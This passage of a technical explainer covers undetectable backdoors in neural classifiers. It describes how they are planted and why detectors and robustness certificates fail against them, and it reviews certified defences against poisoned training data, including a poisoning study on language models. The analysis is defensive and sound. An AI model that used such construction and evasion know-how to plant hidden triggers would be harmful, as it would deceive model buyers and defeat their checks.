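However, the statistical proof does not cover keys this strong. In an honest layer with 100 inputs and 30 rows, the best key has a κ of roughly 0.1, so practically no honest layer would contain a key like the planted one. A tester with unlimited time could therefore expose the backdoor by trying all 2¹⁰⁰ candidates. Bogdanov and colleagues acknowledge this and think it plausible that efficient tests would still fail, but they have no proof. They ran a standard normality test on the rows of a backdoored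 matrix and found nothing unusual. However, the test checks only how the weights in a row are distributed, so it is unlikely to detect a relation that depends on z.

### Robust layers and excessive invariance

The later layers in this construction resemble those designed to guarantee robustness, such as the Lipschitz networks of Hu and colleagues, which get their certificates from an upper bound like β. The same bound helps Snoogle because it stops the later layers from magnifying the small difference Az. Local certificates can't reveal the resulting collisions. To rule them out, the bank would need a lower bound on how much the output changes when the input does, and a layer that compresses its input has no useful lower bound.

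Honest networks also contain colliding pairs at the strengths the theorem covers. Snoogle knows one, while an honest trainer doesn't and has no efficient way to find one. So even if the bank used unlimited computing power to find a colliding pair, this wouldn't show that Snoogle had planted it.

How much harm the key can do is less clear. The proof requires z to be random, so Snoogle can only add a fixed pattern that looks like noise, not choose a change that turns a boot into a shirt. A person might well give the changed picture the same label as the network does, in which case the network's answer isn't wrong.

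Outsiders may also do nearly as well if only the label matters. If inputs could be any real numbers, anyone with the weights could use basic linear algebra to find changes that the first layer maps exactly to zero. A matrix with 256 rows and 784 columns has 528 independent changes of this kind. Inputs must be whole numbers, however, and rounding such a change moves each first-layer output by about 8. An unrelated change of 50 brightness levels per pixel would move each output by about 1,400. By this rough estimate, which doesn't come from the paper, an outsider could alter a picture greatly with less than 1% of the usual effect on the first layer, which would often leave the label unchanged.

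The key matters more where outputs have to be extremely close. Bogdanov and colleagues suggest using it to prove who trained a model. The trainer reveals z, and anyone can check with two queries that the model gives nearly the same output for z as for an input of all zeros. This makes z public, so the trainer can't use it as a secret again. For trainers who want to prove ownership repeatedly, the researchers propose zero-knowledge proofs, which convince a verifier without revealing the secret.

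### A sparse secret in a pre-trained classifier

Choudhary and colleagues start with a trained image classifier, like those people download from public repositories such as Hugging Face. Its encoder turns a picture into a list of features, and fully connected layers then turn the features into class scores. The attacker leaves the encoder unchanged and alters some of the weights in the fully connected layers.

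The attacker adds to these weights both normally distributed noise in every direction and a random multiple of a secret sparse direction. The trigger is a faint pattern that changes each colour value by at most 24 on a scale of 0 to 255. It shifts the encoder's features along the secret direction, and the altered layers pass this shift on until it raises the score of the attacker's chosen class.

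The undetectability proof compares the backdoored classifier with a reference classifier that has the same original weights and the same kind of noise, but no secret direction. Anyone who could efficiently distinguish the two could also solve the sparse PCA problem behind the ReLU construction of 2022. The proof converts a set of sparse PCA samples into weight changes, adds them to the original weights and runs the hypothetical detector on the result. The proof covers a fixed number of fully connected layers. As in the 2022 construction, the detector's advantage tends to zero as the layers get wider, but it isn't negligible in the cryptographic sense.

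Choudhary and colleagues argue that the reference is clean by assuming that the original classifier's top score leads by a certain margin on almost all inputs and that the noise is too weak to overcome this lead, so noise alone changes almost no predictions. In their measurements, the original and the reference agreed on 97.2% to 99.97% of pictures. They conclude that a sound detector has to accept the reference, because it behaves like the original, and therefore can't reliably reject the backdoored version either.

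*Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* objects that ordinary training doesn't produce classifiers with this added noise. This is a serious limitation for a buyer, because the theorem doesn't show that a test for such noise must fail. A bank could reject every classifier whose last layers seem to contain added noise. It would turn away some harmless models, but honest suppliers have little reason to deliver models with such noise.

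The undetectability guarantee still applies if the bank has the original weights. The bank could see that somebody had changed them, but it couldn't efficiently tell whether the change was only noise or also contained a secret direction.

### What the experiments measured

Choudhary and colleagues tested the attack on a small convolutional network (ConvNet), a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer (ViT), using CIFAR-10, house-number digits (SVHN) and German traffic signs (GTSRB). Each figure in the table is an average over ten runs. Attack success is the share of triggered pictures that receive the attacker's label. The last column gives attack success after a defender trained the fully connected layers further on a few hundred clean pictures.

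| Pictures | Network | Original accuracy | Backdoored accuracy | Attack success | Success after further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ConvNet | 80.2% | 74.1% | 99.5% | over 99% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 86.8% | 78.3% | 93.5% | 40.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | ViT | 97.5% | 97.3% | 99.6% | over 99% |
| SVHN | ConvNet | 91.1% | 85.2% | 75.5% | 71.1% |
| SVHN | ResNet-18 | 94.3% | 85.2% | 80.4% | 3.1% |
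| SVHN | ViT | 96.9% | 95.5% | 95.5% | 63.6% |
| GTSRB | ConvNet | 88.7% | 80.8% | 75.0% | 4.9% |
| GTSRB | ResNet-18 | 94.4% | 87.4% | 60.8% | 21.9% |
| GTSRB | ViT | 98.0% | 97.6% | 70.8% | 56.2% |

The attack worked best on the vision transformers, which lost at most 1.4 percentage points of accuracy. On traffic signs, its success varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of 24 to 29 points. Further training removed most of the backdoor in some networks and hardly any in others. This training also quickly restored much of the lost accuracy, so a defender might wrongly conclude that the backdoor was gone.

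The loss of accuracy is a problem for the claim of undetectability. On CIFAR-10, the ResNet-18 reference classifiers were 86.8% accurate, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points, while the backdoored ones were 78.3% accurate, with a standard deviation of 4.3. If both sets of figures are roughly normally distributed, a tester who rejects everything below 85% would reject more than nine in ten backdoored classifiers and almost no references. The tester needs only labelled pictures and the expected accuracy. These ResNet-18 classifiers are therefore easy to distinguish from their references, though this doesn't contradict the theorem, which describes what happens as the layers get wider. The test would work much worse on the vision transformers for CIFAR-10, where the gap is only 0.2 points.

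The researchers didn't treat accuracy as a detector. They tried three published ones: Neural Cleanse, FeatureRE, which looks for triggers in a network's internal features, and UNICORN, which searches both the inputs and the features. Each detector examined 90 backdoored classifiers and 90 references. Added up over all networks and datasets, the results are:

| Detector | Backdoored classifiers flagged | References flagged |
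|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 30 of 90 | 31 of 90 |
| FeatureRE | 29 of 90 | 28 of 90 |
| UNICORN | 28 of 90 | 15 of 90 |

Neural Cleanse and FeatureRE did no better than chance. UNICORN may have picked up a weak signal. It flagged nine of the ten backdoored ResNet-18 house-number classifiers, but also four of the ten reference classifiers. None of the three would be much use to a bank that has to judge a single classifier.

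### Directions that a network has already learned

Choudhary and colleagues add a randomly chosen secret direction, while *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* uses one the network has already learned. A network that distinguishes ships from trucks must represent them differently, so some direction in its internal features leads from ships to trucks. The attacker estimates this direction from examples, keeps only its largest entries, and strengthens the response to it in a layer near the output. The attacker then computes a faint trigger that moves the features of ships in this direction. The change ends up in the weights of the output layer, so the network's design stays the same.

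The researchers, from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, tested a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer on CIFAR-10 and three medical image collections of blood cells, skin lesions and tissue. For each network and collection, they chose two pairs of classes at random and tried to make the network mistake one class in each pair for the other, which gave 16 cases.

In the backdoored networks, the trigger succeeded on 85% to 100% of pictures. The vision transformers lost at most 3 percentage points of accuracy, but the ResNet-18 networks lost up to 9, which is more than the word "negligible" in the paper's abstract suggests.

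The same triggers often worked on clean networks too, succeeding 53% of the time on average over the 16 cases, compared with 93% on the backdoored networks. The difference was largest for the vision transformer for blood cells. A trigger meant to make it classify basophils as eosinophils, two kinds of white blood cell, never worked on the clean network but worked 89% of the time on the backdoored one. For one pair of tissue classes, the figures were 96% and 100%, so the backdoor added almost nothing. The researchers optimised the triggers for the backdoored networks. Triggers optimised for the clean networks might have worked on them more often, so the comparison may overstate the backdoor's effect.

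They tried several defences and stopped each one when it reduced clean accuracy by more than 5%. The table shows how often the trigger still worked afterwards.

| Defence | Lowest success in the 16 cases | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Removing weights | 44% | 100% |
| Limiting the size of weights | 35% | 100% |
| Adding noise to weights | 55% | 100% |

None of these defences removed the backdoor in every case, although some weakened it considerably. Limiting the size of the weights reduced the backdoor's success rate for one pair of tissue classes from 88% to 35%. Neural Cleanse detected none of the 16 backdoors, but it looks for triggers that work on every class, whereas these are meant to change how the network classifies inputs from only one. The researchers also note that enough further training will remove the backdoor, because the defender is then effectively retraining the network.

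The researchers have no proof that the backdoor is undetectable. The 2022 proof requires a random secret direction and honest weights with a known distribution, and neither condition holds here. They concede that a capable tester could estimate the direction, because it follows from the classes the network has learned to separate. They conjecture that the tester still couldn't tell whether somebody had strengthened it, since trained weights naturally vary more in some directions than in others. The conjecture is hard to prove or refute because nobody has an exact description of how trained weights are distributed.

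The conjecture also assumes that the tester sees only one network and can't train clean ones for comparison. A bank with the training data and enough computing power could train its own networks and measure how strongly they normally respond along the suspected direction. The paper doesn't claim that the backdoor would go undetected in such a comparison.

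## What undetectability implies for certifying a network

A valid certificate rules out every trigger no longer than its radius, so a bank that can't detect backdoors might try to certify its network instead. Goldwasser and colleagues call undetectable backdoors a "significant theoretical roadblock" to certification. They imagine a training algorithm whose networks have no adversarial examples. If a trainer can plant an undetectable backdoor with respect to this algorithm, every input to the backdoored network has an adversarial example, but no efficient algorithm can tell that network from a robust one. They add that this reasoning holds for any robust learning algorithm developed in the future.

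A network with no adversarial examples is an idealisation. If inputs can vary continuously, a classifier that uses both labels has a boundary between them, and inputs close to it have adversarial examples. The argument still holds if most ordinary inputs lie far enough from the boundary.

### A certifier is also a detector

Suppose an efficient algorithm C takes a network f, an input x and a radius r, and answers either "certified" or "unknown". C is sound if it answers "certified" only when f gives the same label to every input within r of x.

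If a network has a white-box undetectable backdoor that works on every input and changes it by at most γ, then for any x the key holder can find an x′ within γ of x that gets the other label. The statement C would have to certify is therefore false, so C never certifies a backdoored network at radius γ.

Let p be the probability that C certifies an honestly trained network at radius γ on a random training input x. A tester can run C on an unknown network at a random training input and output "honest" if C certifies and "backdoored" if it doesn't. The tester outputs "honest" with probability p on honest networks and never on backdoored ones, so its advantage is p. Undetectability means that every efficient tester has negligible advantage, so p must be negligible.

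C therefore almost never certifies honest networks at radius γ, however robust they are. It makes no mistakes, but it nearly always returns "unknown".

Even a certifier that rarely succeeded would make a good detector, because a single certificate at radius γ proves that the network has no backdoor of this kind. If C certified 1% of the inputs of each honest network, a tester who tried 500 inputs would get at least one certificate about 99.3% of the time.

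The argument still holds approximately if C or the key sometimes fails. If C issues a false certificate with probability at most α, then p can exceed α by only a negligible amount. If the key fails on a share η of the inputs, C may certify those, so p can be as large as η. In the main experiment by Collins and colleagues, the key had a length of about 6.3 and changed 86.9% of predictions, so a sound certifier could certify at most 13.1% of those inputs at radius 6.3.

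### Hidden structures in matrices and graphs

Computer scientists use the same argument for problems unrelated to neural networks, often under the name "quiet planting". They hide a structure in a random object so well that no efficient algorithm should be able to detect it. No efficient algorithm can then certify that ordinary random objects lack the structure. For a neural network, the hidden structure is an adversarial example near every input.

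*Average-case Hardness of RIP Certification* (2016) applies the argument to matrices that nearly preserve the length of every vector with few non-zero entries, a property that helps to recover compressed signals. An efficient certifier for this property could also detect an unusually dense group of connections hidden in a random graph. Researchers widely believe that no efficient algorithm can do this if the group is small enough. *Spectral Planting and the Hardness of Refuting Cuts, Colorability, and Communities* (2020) hides colourings with unusually few colours in random graphs, as evidence that it is hard to certify that a graph needs more colours. *Strong Refutation of Random Ordering CSPs* (2026) uses the method for puzzles about ordering items.

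*Is Planted Coloring Easier than Planted Clique?* (2023) proves a kind of converse for tests that compute low-degree polynomials of the data, a class that includes many known algorithms. Whenever it is hard for such tests to certify that a structure is absent, there is a distribution of objects with the structure that proves this hardness. If a similar result held for neural networks, then whenever these tests failed to certify honest networks, there would be a set of vulnerable networks that they couldn't distinguish from honest ones. But the theorem doesn't show how to generate such objects, so it wouldn't give Snoogle a backdoor or a key.

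### Reading the proof backwards

The proof also limits what Snoogle can do. Suppose that an efficient, sound certifier succeeds on honest networks at radius r often enough that p is not negligible. Then no white-box undetectable backdoor, whether known or not yet invented, can work on every input with a trigger of length r or less, because the certifier would expose it.

On CIFAR-10, the best of Hu and colleagues' Lipschitz networks had a certified accuracy of 82% at radius 0.14. Suppose the bank orders such a network and runs the certifier on ten random test pictures. If the network has no backdoor, the chance that the certifier certifies none of the ten is only about four in a hundred million. If Snoogle has added a signature backdoor with 512-bit signatures, the trigger has length at most 0.09, so a sound certifier won't certify any of the ten at radius 0.14.

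*CBD* (2023) points out that strong certificates usually require robust training, for which the defender needs full access to the training process. The bank can reduce this obstacle by specifying a robust training procedure, letting Snoogle run it, and certifying the delivered weights itself. Snoogle can still cheat during training, but a network with a short trigger would fail the check.

A certificate at radius r gives no information about triggers longer than r. If a backdoor is white-box undetectable, an efficient certifier must succeed about equally often on honest and backdoored networks at every radius. If it certifies 80% of inputs at radius 0.01 in honest networks with random cosine features, it must also certify about 80% in backdoored ones, even though adding the key to any input reverses the network's decision.

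*Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2020) reaches a similar conclusion without cryptography. A certified model resists backdoors that work like small adversarial changes, but certification doesn't help if the trigger is a physical object or part of the picture's content. Certifying a larger radius doesn't always fix this, because some changes should alter the answer, such as adding a horizontal line to the top of a handwritten 1 so that it looks like a 7.

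The guarantee in *CBD*, a certified backdoor detector, depends on the trigger's size and how well it keeps working under noise. Signature triggers don't withstand noise, so a guarantee for noise-resistant triggers doesn't conflict with the undetectability proof for signature backdoors.

### Are the honest networks robust?

The theorem holds for any white-box undetectable backdoor, but it is interesting only if the honest networks are robust at radius γ. If they aren't, a sound certifier has to return "unknown" even without a backdoor. The table shows which constructions meet both conditions.

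| Construction | Undetectable even with the weights | Honest networks robust at the trigger's length |
|---|---|---|
| Digital signature | no | yes, if the training is robust |
| Random cosine features | yes | no |
| Obfuscated network | yes, if honest suppliers also obfuscate | yes, if the training is robust |
| Sparse secret in a pre-trained classifier | yes, compared with a noisy reference | not shown |

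Honest networks with random cosine features have adversarial examples at a distance of about 1, while the backdoor key has a length of at least 2. Goldwasser and colleagues acknowledge that such examples exist, though they cite evidence that networks with random features may be more robust than ordinary ones. Fitting the output weights with a method for certifiably robust linear classifiers doesn't solve the problem, because that method protects against changes to the features, and a small change to the input can change the features completely.

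A rough calculation, which isn't in their paper, gives the scale. With 1,200 cosine neurons, the list of features has a length of about √600, or 24.5. No linear classifier of the kind used here can guarantee that its label stays the same when the features change by more than that. But moving the input by a distance of 1 typically changes the features by about √1,200, or 34.6.

By contrast, Snoogle can add the signature backdoor to a network from any training procedure, including a robust one, but anyone with the weights can see the circuit that implements it. A certifier that reads the weights can answer "unknown" when it finds such a circuit and still certify honest networks.

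The signature construction proves that no certifier limited to querying the network can be both efficient and sound and still certify a useful share of inputs at a radius equal to the trigger's length. This is hardly surprising, because the ball around an input contains far too many points to query, and one secret exception among them makes the certificate false. The checksum version of the backdoor shows much the same without cryptography. Randomized smoothing needs only queries because it certifies a new function instead of the delivered network.

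The signature backdoor does more to undermine a common test of robustness, in which researchers attack a network to see whether they can find adversarial examples. If Snoogle adds a signature backdoor to a robust network, every efficient attack will fail, although every application now has an adversarial example. Goldwasser and colleagues compare this with earlier work by Garg and colleagues, who used signatures to build classifiers whose adversarial examples exist but are infeasible to find. Such a classifier is safe in practice if nobody has the signing key, but Snoogle has the key to its backdoor and can use it to produce adversarial examples.

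The obfuscated networks of Kalavasis and colleagues meet both conditions if the honest supplier trains a robust network before obfuscating it. No efficient certifier could certify these networks, even at very small radii, because Snoogle can make the trigger arbitrarily short.

This is a special case of the roadblock because the honest supplier has made the network unreadable. The theorem assumes that the certifier gets only the finished network. An honest supplier could also hand over the original network and the random numbers used to obfuscate it. The bank could then repeat the obfuscation, check that the result matches, and certify the original, but the supplier would lose the secrecy that obfuscation was meant to protect.

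### What unlimited computing time would change

If the honest network is robust at x and the backdoored one isn't, an exhaustive search of the ball around x will reveal the difference. In the example with 256-bit signatures, the bank could keep the rest of an application fixed and try every setting of the 257 digits that Snoogle may change. The obstacle is the amount of computation, since there are about 2 × 10⁷⁷ combinations.

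A complete verifier uses a cleverer search but faces the same obstacle. If the bank runs one on an otherwise robust network with a signature backdoor, every counterexample contains a valid signature, so finding one quickly would mean forging Snoogle's signature.

Exact verifiers avoid the theorem only by taking more than polynomial time, and they must be slow on honest robust networks too, not just on backdoored ones. If a verifier usually finished within some polynomial time limit on honest robust networks, the bank could stop it at that limit and treat unfinished runs as "unknown". The bank would then have an efficient certifier, and its success on honest networks would expose the backdoor. The proof also requires certificates that are sound for the deployed program, and floating-point errors can make them unsound.

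Unlimited computing time doesn't help a certifier against the backdoor of Bogdanov and colleagues, whose key yields very different inputs with nearly the same output. They write that such backdoors would make it impossible to certify the robustness of the affected networks. This is true if robustness means that distant inputs never have nearly identical outputs. A sound certifier never certifies the backdoored networks, so if the total variation distance between honest and backdoored networks is ε, it can certify at most a share ε of the honest ones, however long it runs. Almost all honest networks also contain such pairs of inputs, so they lack this kind of robustness anyway. Ordinary local certificates are still possible for these networks.

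Goldwasser and colleagues also mention an earlier result about an artificial learning task. A learner with unlimited time can find a robust classifier for this task, but every efficient learner produces a classifier that has adversarial examples. This result shows that a robust network can be hard to produce, whereas an undetectable backdoor makes it hard to prove that a network is robust.

### How far the result reaches in practice

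Researchers who have built on the 2022 paper by Goldwasser and colleagues dispute how widely its white-box result applies. Goldwasser and colleagues call their findings "decisive negative results" for current ways of holding outside trainers accountable. Ngo and colleagues object that the random-feature method is "not always relevant" to modern machine learning, and Choudhary and colleagues similarly object that the white-box constructions don't cover pre-trained networks.

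The remark about every conceivable robust learning algorithm also needs a qualification. The roadblock follows for any robust algorithm that has a white-box undetectable backdoor, but that doesn't mean every robust algorithm has one. The converse rules out short triggers of this kind for algorithms whose networks are easy to certify, so a bank that orders such a network has some protection.

The roadblock could matter most for networks that are robust but nobody can certify efficiently. Adversarial training, which teaches a network to answer correctly on deliberately altered inputs, might produce some of these. Attacks may fail on such a network even though certifiers can't prove anything about it. The theorem doesn't show that such a network has an undetectable backdoor, but the converse doesn't rule one out. The obfuscated networks show that such cases are possible in principle. It remains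 open whether an ordinary robust training method, without obfuscation, can have a white-box undetectable backdoor with a trigger short enough to matter.

The attacker also needs enough control over training. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers an attacker who can influence the network only through the labels of poisoned examples. The attacker labels a sample of inputs using V, the rule that decides which inputs are triggers, and training produces a network that responds to triggers. Anyone can then tell whether a new input is a trigger by checking the network's response, so training has in effect learned V. If the backdoor fires on 95% of triggers and 1% of other inputs, this learned copy of V is wrong on at most 5% of inputs.

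A defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same procedure and get an equally good copy of the trigger rule V. If V is too hard for any efficient algorithm to learn, the attacker can't install it through labels. Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using two trigger rules that each depended on a secret key. When the key was a single secret position, the attack's success and the defender's ability to recover the rule rose together. When recovering the key required solving a hard lattice-type problem, both stayed at chance.

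Kaneko's theorem means that an attacker who can only mislabel training data can't give a trigger rule the protection of a digital signature. It doesn't remove the roadblock, because the 2022 constructions depend on the attacker controlling the random numbers or the finished network, which the theorem doesn't cover. The defender also needs labelled examples of triggers, which a bank checking a new network doesn't have, and recovering a trigger rule is a different task from detecting that a backdoor exists.

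## Certified defences against poisoned training data

If the bank trains the classifier itself instead of hiring Snoogle, Snoogle can influence the network only through the training data, for instance by adding false loan records to a dataset that the bank buys. A certified poisoning defence is a training procedure with a proof that a limited number of such changes can't alter a given prediction.

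Let A be the procedure, T the training set and A(T, x) the label that the resulting classifier gives to x. A certificate of size ρ for x is a proof of this statement:

for every training set U that differs from T by at most ρ changes, A(U, x) = A(T, x).

This guarantee has the same form as a local robustness certificate, but the distance is between training sets instead of inputs. It also covers the training procedure A rather than one finished network, so the bank needs to know what A would have done with other data.

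The bank has only the data it received, which may already contain Snoogle's records. A certificate computed from that data still works, because the distance between two training sets is the same in both directions. If the certificate computed from the poisoned set has size ρ, and the clean set is at most ρ changes away, a model trained on the clean set would have given x the same label.

### Voting over separate parts of the data

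Levine and Feizi (2020) describe the simplest procedure in *Deep Partition Aggregation*. They divide the training set into k parts, train one network on each part, and return the label that gets the most votes. A hash function assigns each example to a part. For images, it adds up the pixel values and takes the remainder after dividing by k. The part depends only on the example, so adding or deleting one example never moves another. They also sort the examples and fix the random seed for each part, so that an unchanged part always produces the same network.

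Suppose the bank uses 100 parts, and 70 networks approve an application while 30 refuse it. Inserting or deleting a record changes one part, so it can affect only one network. In the worst case, that network switches from approval to refusal, which cuts the lead from 40 votes to 38. After 19 such changes, approval still wins by 51 to 49. A twentieth could produce a tie. The bank can therefore certify the decision against 19 inserted or deleted records, whatever its tie-breaking rule.

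In general, if n_c networks vote for the winning label c, the certified number of changes is

ρ = ⌊(n_c − max(n_c′ + t_c′)) / 2⌋,

where the maximum runs over all other labels c′. The term t_c′ is 1 if c′ would win a tie against c and 0 otherwise, and the half-brackets mean rounding down.

If Snoogle alters an existing record, the record may move from one part to another. An alteration therefore counts as two changes, so the 70–30 vote certifies the prediction against only nine alterations.

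The table gives some of Levine and Feizi's results. The last column shows the largest number of insertions or deletions for which at least half of the test images have a correct and certified label.

| Images | Training images | Parts | Accuracy of one network | Accuracy of the vote | Median certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 60,000 | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| Handwritten digits | 60,000 | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
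| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| German traffic signs | 39,209 | 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| German traffic signs | 39,209 | 100 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |

No certificate can exceed half the number of parts, so a large certificate needs many parts, and each network then sees little data. With 3,000 parts, a network that classifies digits trains on about 20 images and is wrong half the time, but the vote is still right 93% of the time. On CIFAR-10, which is harder, going from 50 parts to 250 raises the theoretical maximum from 25 to 125 but lowers the median certificate, because the networks no longer agree.

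*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) obtains somewhat stronger guarantees from the same data by reusing each example in several networks. If a learner needs n examples to predict well, a set of N examples can be split into N/n useful parts, and voting tolerates at most about N/(2n) poisoned examples. If the conjecture in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) is true, no defence can beat voting by more than a constant factor, provided the voting networks use the most data-efficient learner available. Tasks that take a lot of data to learn would then be inherently hard to protect.

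The bank can certify more if it trusts the images and doubts only the labels. In a second version of the method, every network uses features learned from all the images without labels, then learns labels only from its own part. With 1,000 parts, the median certificate on CIFAR-10 rises to 392 false labels, and the vote is 89% accurate. For telling handwritten 1s from 7s, a specialised form of the method certified every correctly classified digit, 95.5% of the total, against 5,952 false labels out of 13,007. These certificates don't cover an attacker who also adds a trigger to the training images, as Gu and colleagues did in 2017.

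### Adding noise to the training data

Randomized smoothing can also cover training. Wang, Cao and colleagues (2020), in *On Certifying Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, treat training and prediction as a single function whose input is the training set and the test image. They add random noise to all of this input, train many networks on different noisy copies, and take a majority vote of their predictions. If the majority is large enough, a limited number of changes anywhere in the input can't reverse the vote.

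One experiment tested this defence on images of 1s and 7s with purely black and white pixels. Random noise flipped each pixel and each label with probability 0.1. The experiment trained 10,000 two-layer networks, each on a noisy copy of the same 100 digits. For 36% of 1,000 test images, the predicted label was correct and would provably stay correct if an attacker changed at most two pixel or label values.

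The guarantee covers changes to only two of the about 79,000 values in the combined input. Poisoning one training example with a single-pixel trigger and a false label changes two values, and adding the trigger to the test image changes a third. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover even one poisoned example of this kind. Wang and colleagues conclude that existing smoothing methods have "limited effectiveness" against backdoors.

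The defence of Weber, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *RAB*, measures changes by their ℓ2 length. They add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every training image, train up to 1,000 networks on different noisy copies, and let them vote. Let δᵢ be the pattern that the attacker added to the i-th poisoned image, and let p_A and p_B be the vote shares of the top label and the runner-up. The vote on a triggered test image is the same as it would have been without the patterns in the training images, as long as

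√(‖δ₁‖² + … + ‖δᵣ‖²) < (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

The right-hand side is the certified radius from ordinary smoothing, but here it limits the combined change to all r poisoned images. If they all carry the same pattern, the pattern's maximum length shrinks by a factor of √r. If σ is 0.5, all 1,000 networks agree, and the bank accepts a 0.1% risk of a false certificate, the radius is about 1.23. A single pixel changed from black to white has length 1, so the certificate covers this trigger in one training image but not in two. It would cover a pixel changed by a tenth of the range in up to about 150 images.

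Weber and colleagues tested triggers of length 0.1: one pixel, four pixels, and a faint pattern over the whole image. They fine-tuned pre-trained networks on a small set that included poisoned images. Among triggered test images that had fooled an ordinary network, their method gave a correct, certified label to 23–24% of the digits, 24–25% of the CIFAR-10 images and 9–16% of the images from ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Accuracy on clean images fell by less than 4 percentage points.

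The certified method labelled about 40% of the triggered digits correctly, including labels it couldn't certify. With a detector that removes suspicious training examples but offers no guarantee, 57–64% were correct. On CIFAR-10, the certified method did better, with about 43% correct against at most 31% for any of the three detectors tested. So a defence with a guarantee doesn't always protect less well in practice than one without.

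The theorem compares two training sets with the same labels. If Snoogle has added triggers and also mislabelled the images, the certificate shows only that removing the triggers would not change the prediction. The false labels could still do harm, and Weber and colleagues say that their guarantee does not cover attacks on the labels.

### Training on random samples

Voting among networks trained on fixed parts of the data limits how many of them a poisoned example can affect, while adding noise limits the effect of each example. Several later methods combine the two. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026) describes two of the earlier combinations.

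Jinyuan Jia and colleagues used bagging, in which many networks vote on each prediction. Each network trains on a bag of k examples, drawn at random with replacement from the n training examples. If m examples are poisoned, a bag contains none of them with probability (1 − m/n)ᵏ. The proof assumes that a single poisoned example in a bag gives the attacker full control of that network. With bags of 100 and 0.1% of the data poisoned, about 90% of the bags are clean. The attacker can then switch at most about 10% of the votes, so any two-way decision with more than 60% support is safe. With 1% poisoned, only 37% of the bags are clean, so bagging can't certify anything.

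BagFlip, by Zhang and colleagues, also flips the values of features and labels at random. Its certificate can therefore cover a trigger in the test input, with the trigger's size measured by the number of values it changes. As Rose and Oprea point out, BagFlip uses the same flipping rule for features and labels. If the features are black or white pixels and there are ten classes, it can't certify against attacks that change labels.

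Their own framework lets the bank set four limits: how many examples the attacker can poison, how far each one can move, whether its label can change, and how far the test input can move. The procedure draws a bag, adds noise to the features, the test input and, if wanted, the labels, and then trains a network. It repeats this thousands of times.

The certificate uses f-divergences, a family of measures of how much two probability distributions differ. For a convex function f with f(1) = 0, the divergence between distributions ν′ and ν is the average under ν of f(ν′/ν), where ν′/ν is the ratio of their densities. The total variation distance from the first section is one example. The bank first bounds the divergence between the distributions of noisy bags it would get with and without the attack. It then solves a small optimisation problem to check whether a divergence within that bound could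 let the runner-up win.

The total variation distance shows how the parts fit together. Suppose the attacker moves each poisoned image by at most ε and leaves the labels and the test input alone. A bag with s poisoned images then moves by at most ε√s, and the share of votes that can change is at most

the sum over s of Pr[the bag contains s poisoned images] × (2Φ(ε√s / 2σ) − 1).

With bags of 100 and 1% of the data poisoned, as before, bagging alone has to allow for 63% of the votes changing. With the noise, and with ε and σ both equal to 1, the sum is about 29%, so the bank can certify a two-way decision with at least 79% support. The bank can also cover a trigger of length ε_te in the test input by replacing ε√s with √(sε² + ε_te²).

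Rose and Oprea compared their method with that of Weber and colleagues on images of the digits 1 and 7, for triggers of length up to 1 in both training and test images. Weber and colleagues' method certified almost nothing once more than 0.5% of the training images were poisoned. Rose and Oprea's had a certified accuracy above 45% when 2% were poisoned. Without bagging, covering that many poisoned images would require noise so strong that the networks couldn't learn.

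The improvement depends on the trigger being small. On the full set of ten digits, a limit of 1 on each image's change gave much larger certificates than no limit, but at a limit of 2 the advantage almost disappeared. Noise on the labels helped only in tasks with two classes. In the task of telling 1s from 7s, it extended the certificates to attackers who change both images and labels in up to 3.5% of the training set. The framework covers attackers who replace examples but not those who insert or delete them. It requires 10,000 networks for the digits and 1,000 for CIFAR-10.

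### Bounding the weights that training can reach

All these methods train many networks. Another approach trains one network in the usual way and calculates a bound on how far changes to the training data could have moved its weights. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) introduced such certificates for any model trained with gradient descent or a similar method. *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) extended them to more kinds of change to the data, including the removal of examples, and added tighter ways of computing the bounds.

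The simplest version keeps an interval for every weight, wide enough to contain every value that an allowed attack could have produced. At each training step, it computes the smallest and largest possible gradient and updates both ends of the interval. After training, the bank runs the test input through the network with intervals in place of weights, much as a verifier does with intervals of inputs. If the network predicts the same label for all weights in the intervals, the prediction has a certificate.

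The intervals grow as training continues, which loosens the bounds. Suppose each training step averages the gradients of 100 examples, and the trainer limits each gradient to between −1 and 1. An attacker who controls one example in the batch can shift the average by up to 0.02, which moves the weight by up to 0.002 at a learning rate of 0.1. If the attacker controls one example in every batch, these shifts can total 2 after a thousand steps, which is larger than most weights in a typical network. The gradients also depend on the other weights, which are uncertain too, so the intervals widen even faster. Sosnin and colleagues therefore also use mixed-integer programming, which tracks how the quantities depend on one another. It gives tighter bounds but needs more computation.

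These certificates are sound but incomplete, so a failed attempt at certification doesn't mean an attack exists. Their main advantage is that the bank can apply them to a training procedure it already uses, including another defence.

Differential privacy, originally meant to protect the people in a data set, also leads to certificates. A training procedure is ε-differentially private if changing one example multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε. After m changes, the factor is at most e^(mε). Suppose ε is 0.1 and the procedure has a 0.1 probability of producing a network that refuses a given application. Ten poisoned records can raise this probability to at most 0.27, so approval remains more likely. With 20 records, the bound is 0.74, which no longer guarantees that approval is more likely. Rose and Oprea list recent work of this kind, including a 2026 paper by Saxena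 and colleagues that gives certificates for the standard private version of gradient descent. They also mention certificates from 2025 and 2026 for networks that classify the nodes of a graph.

### How many poisoned examples an attack needs

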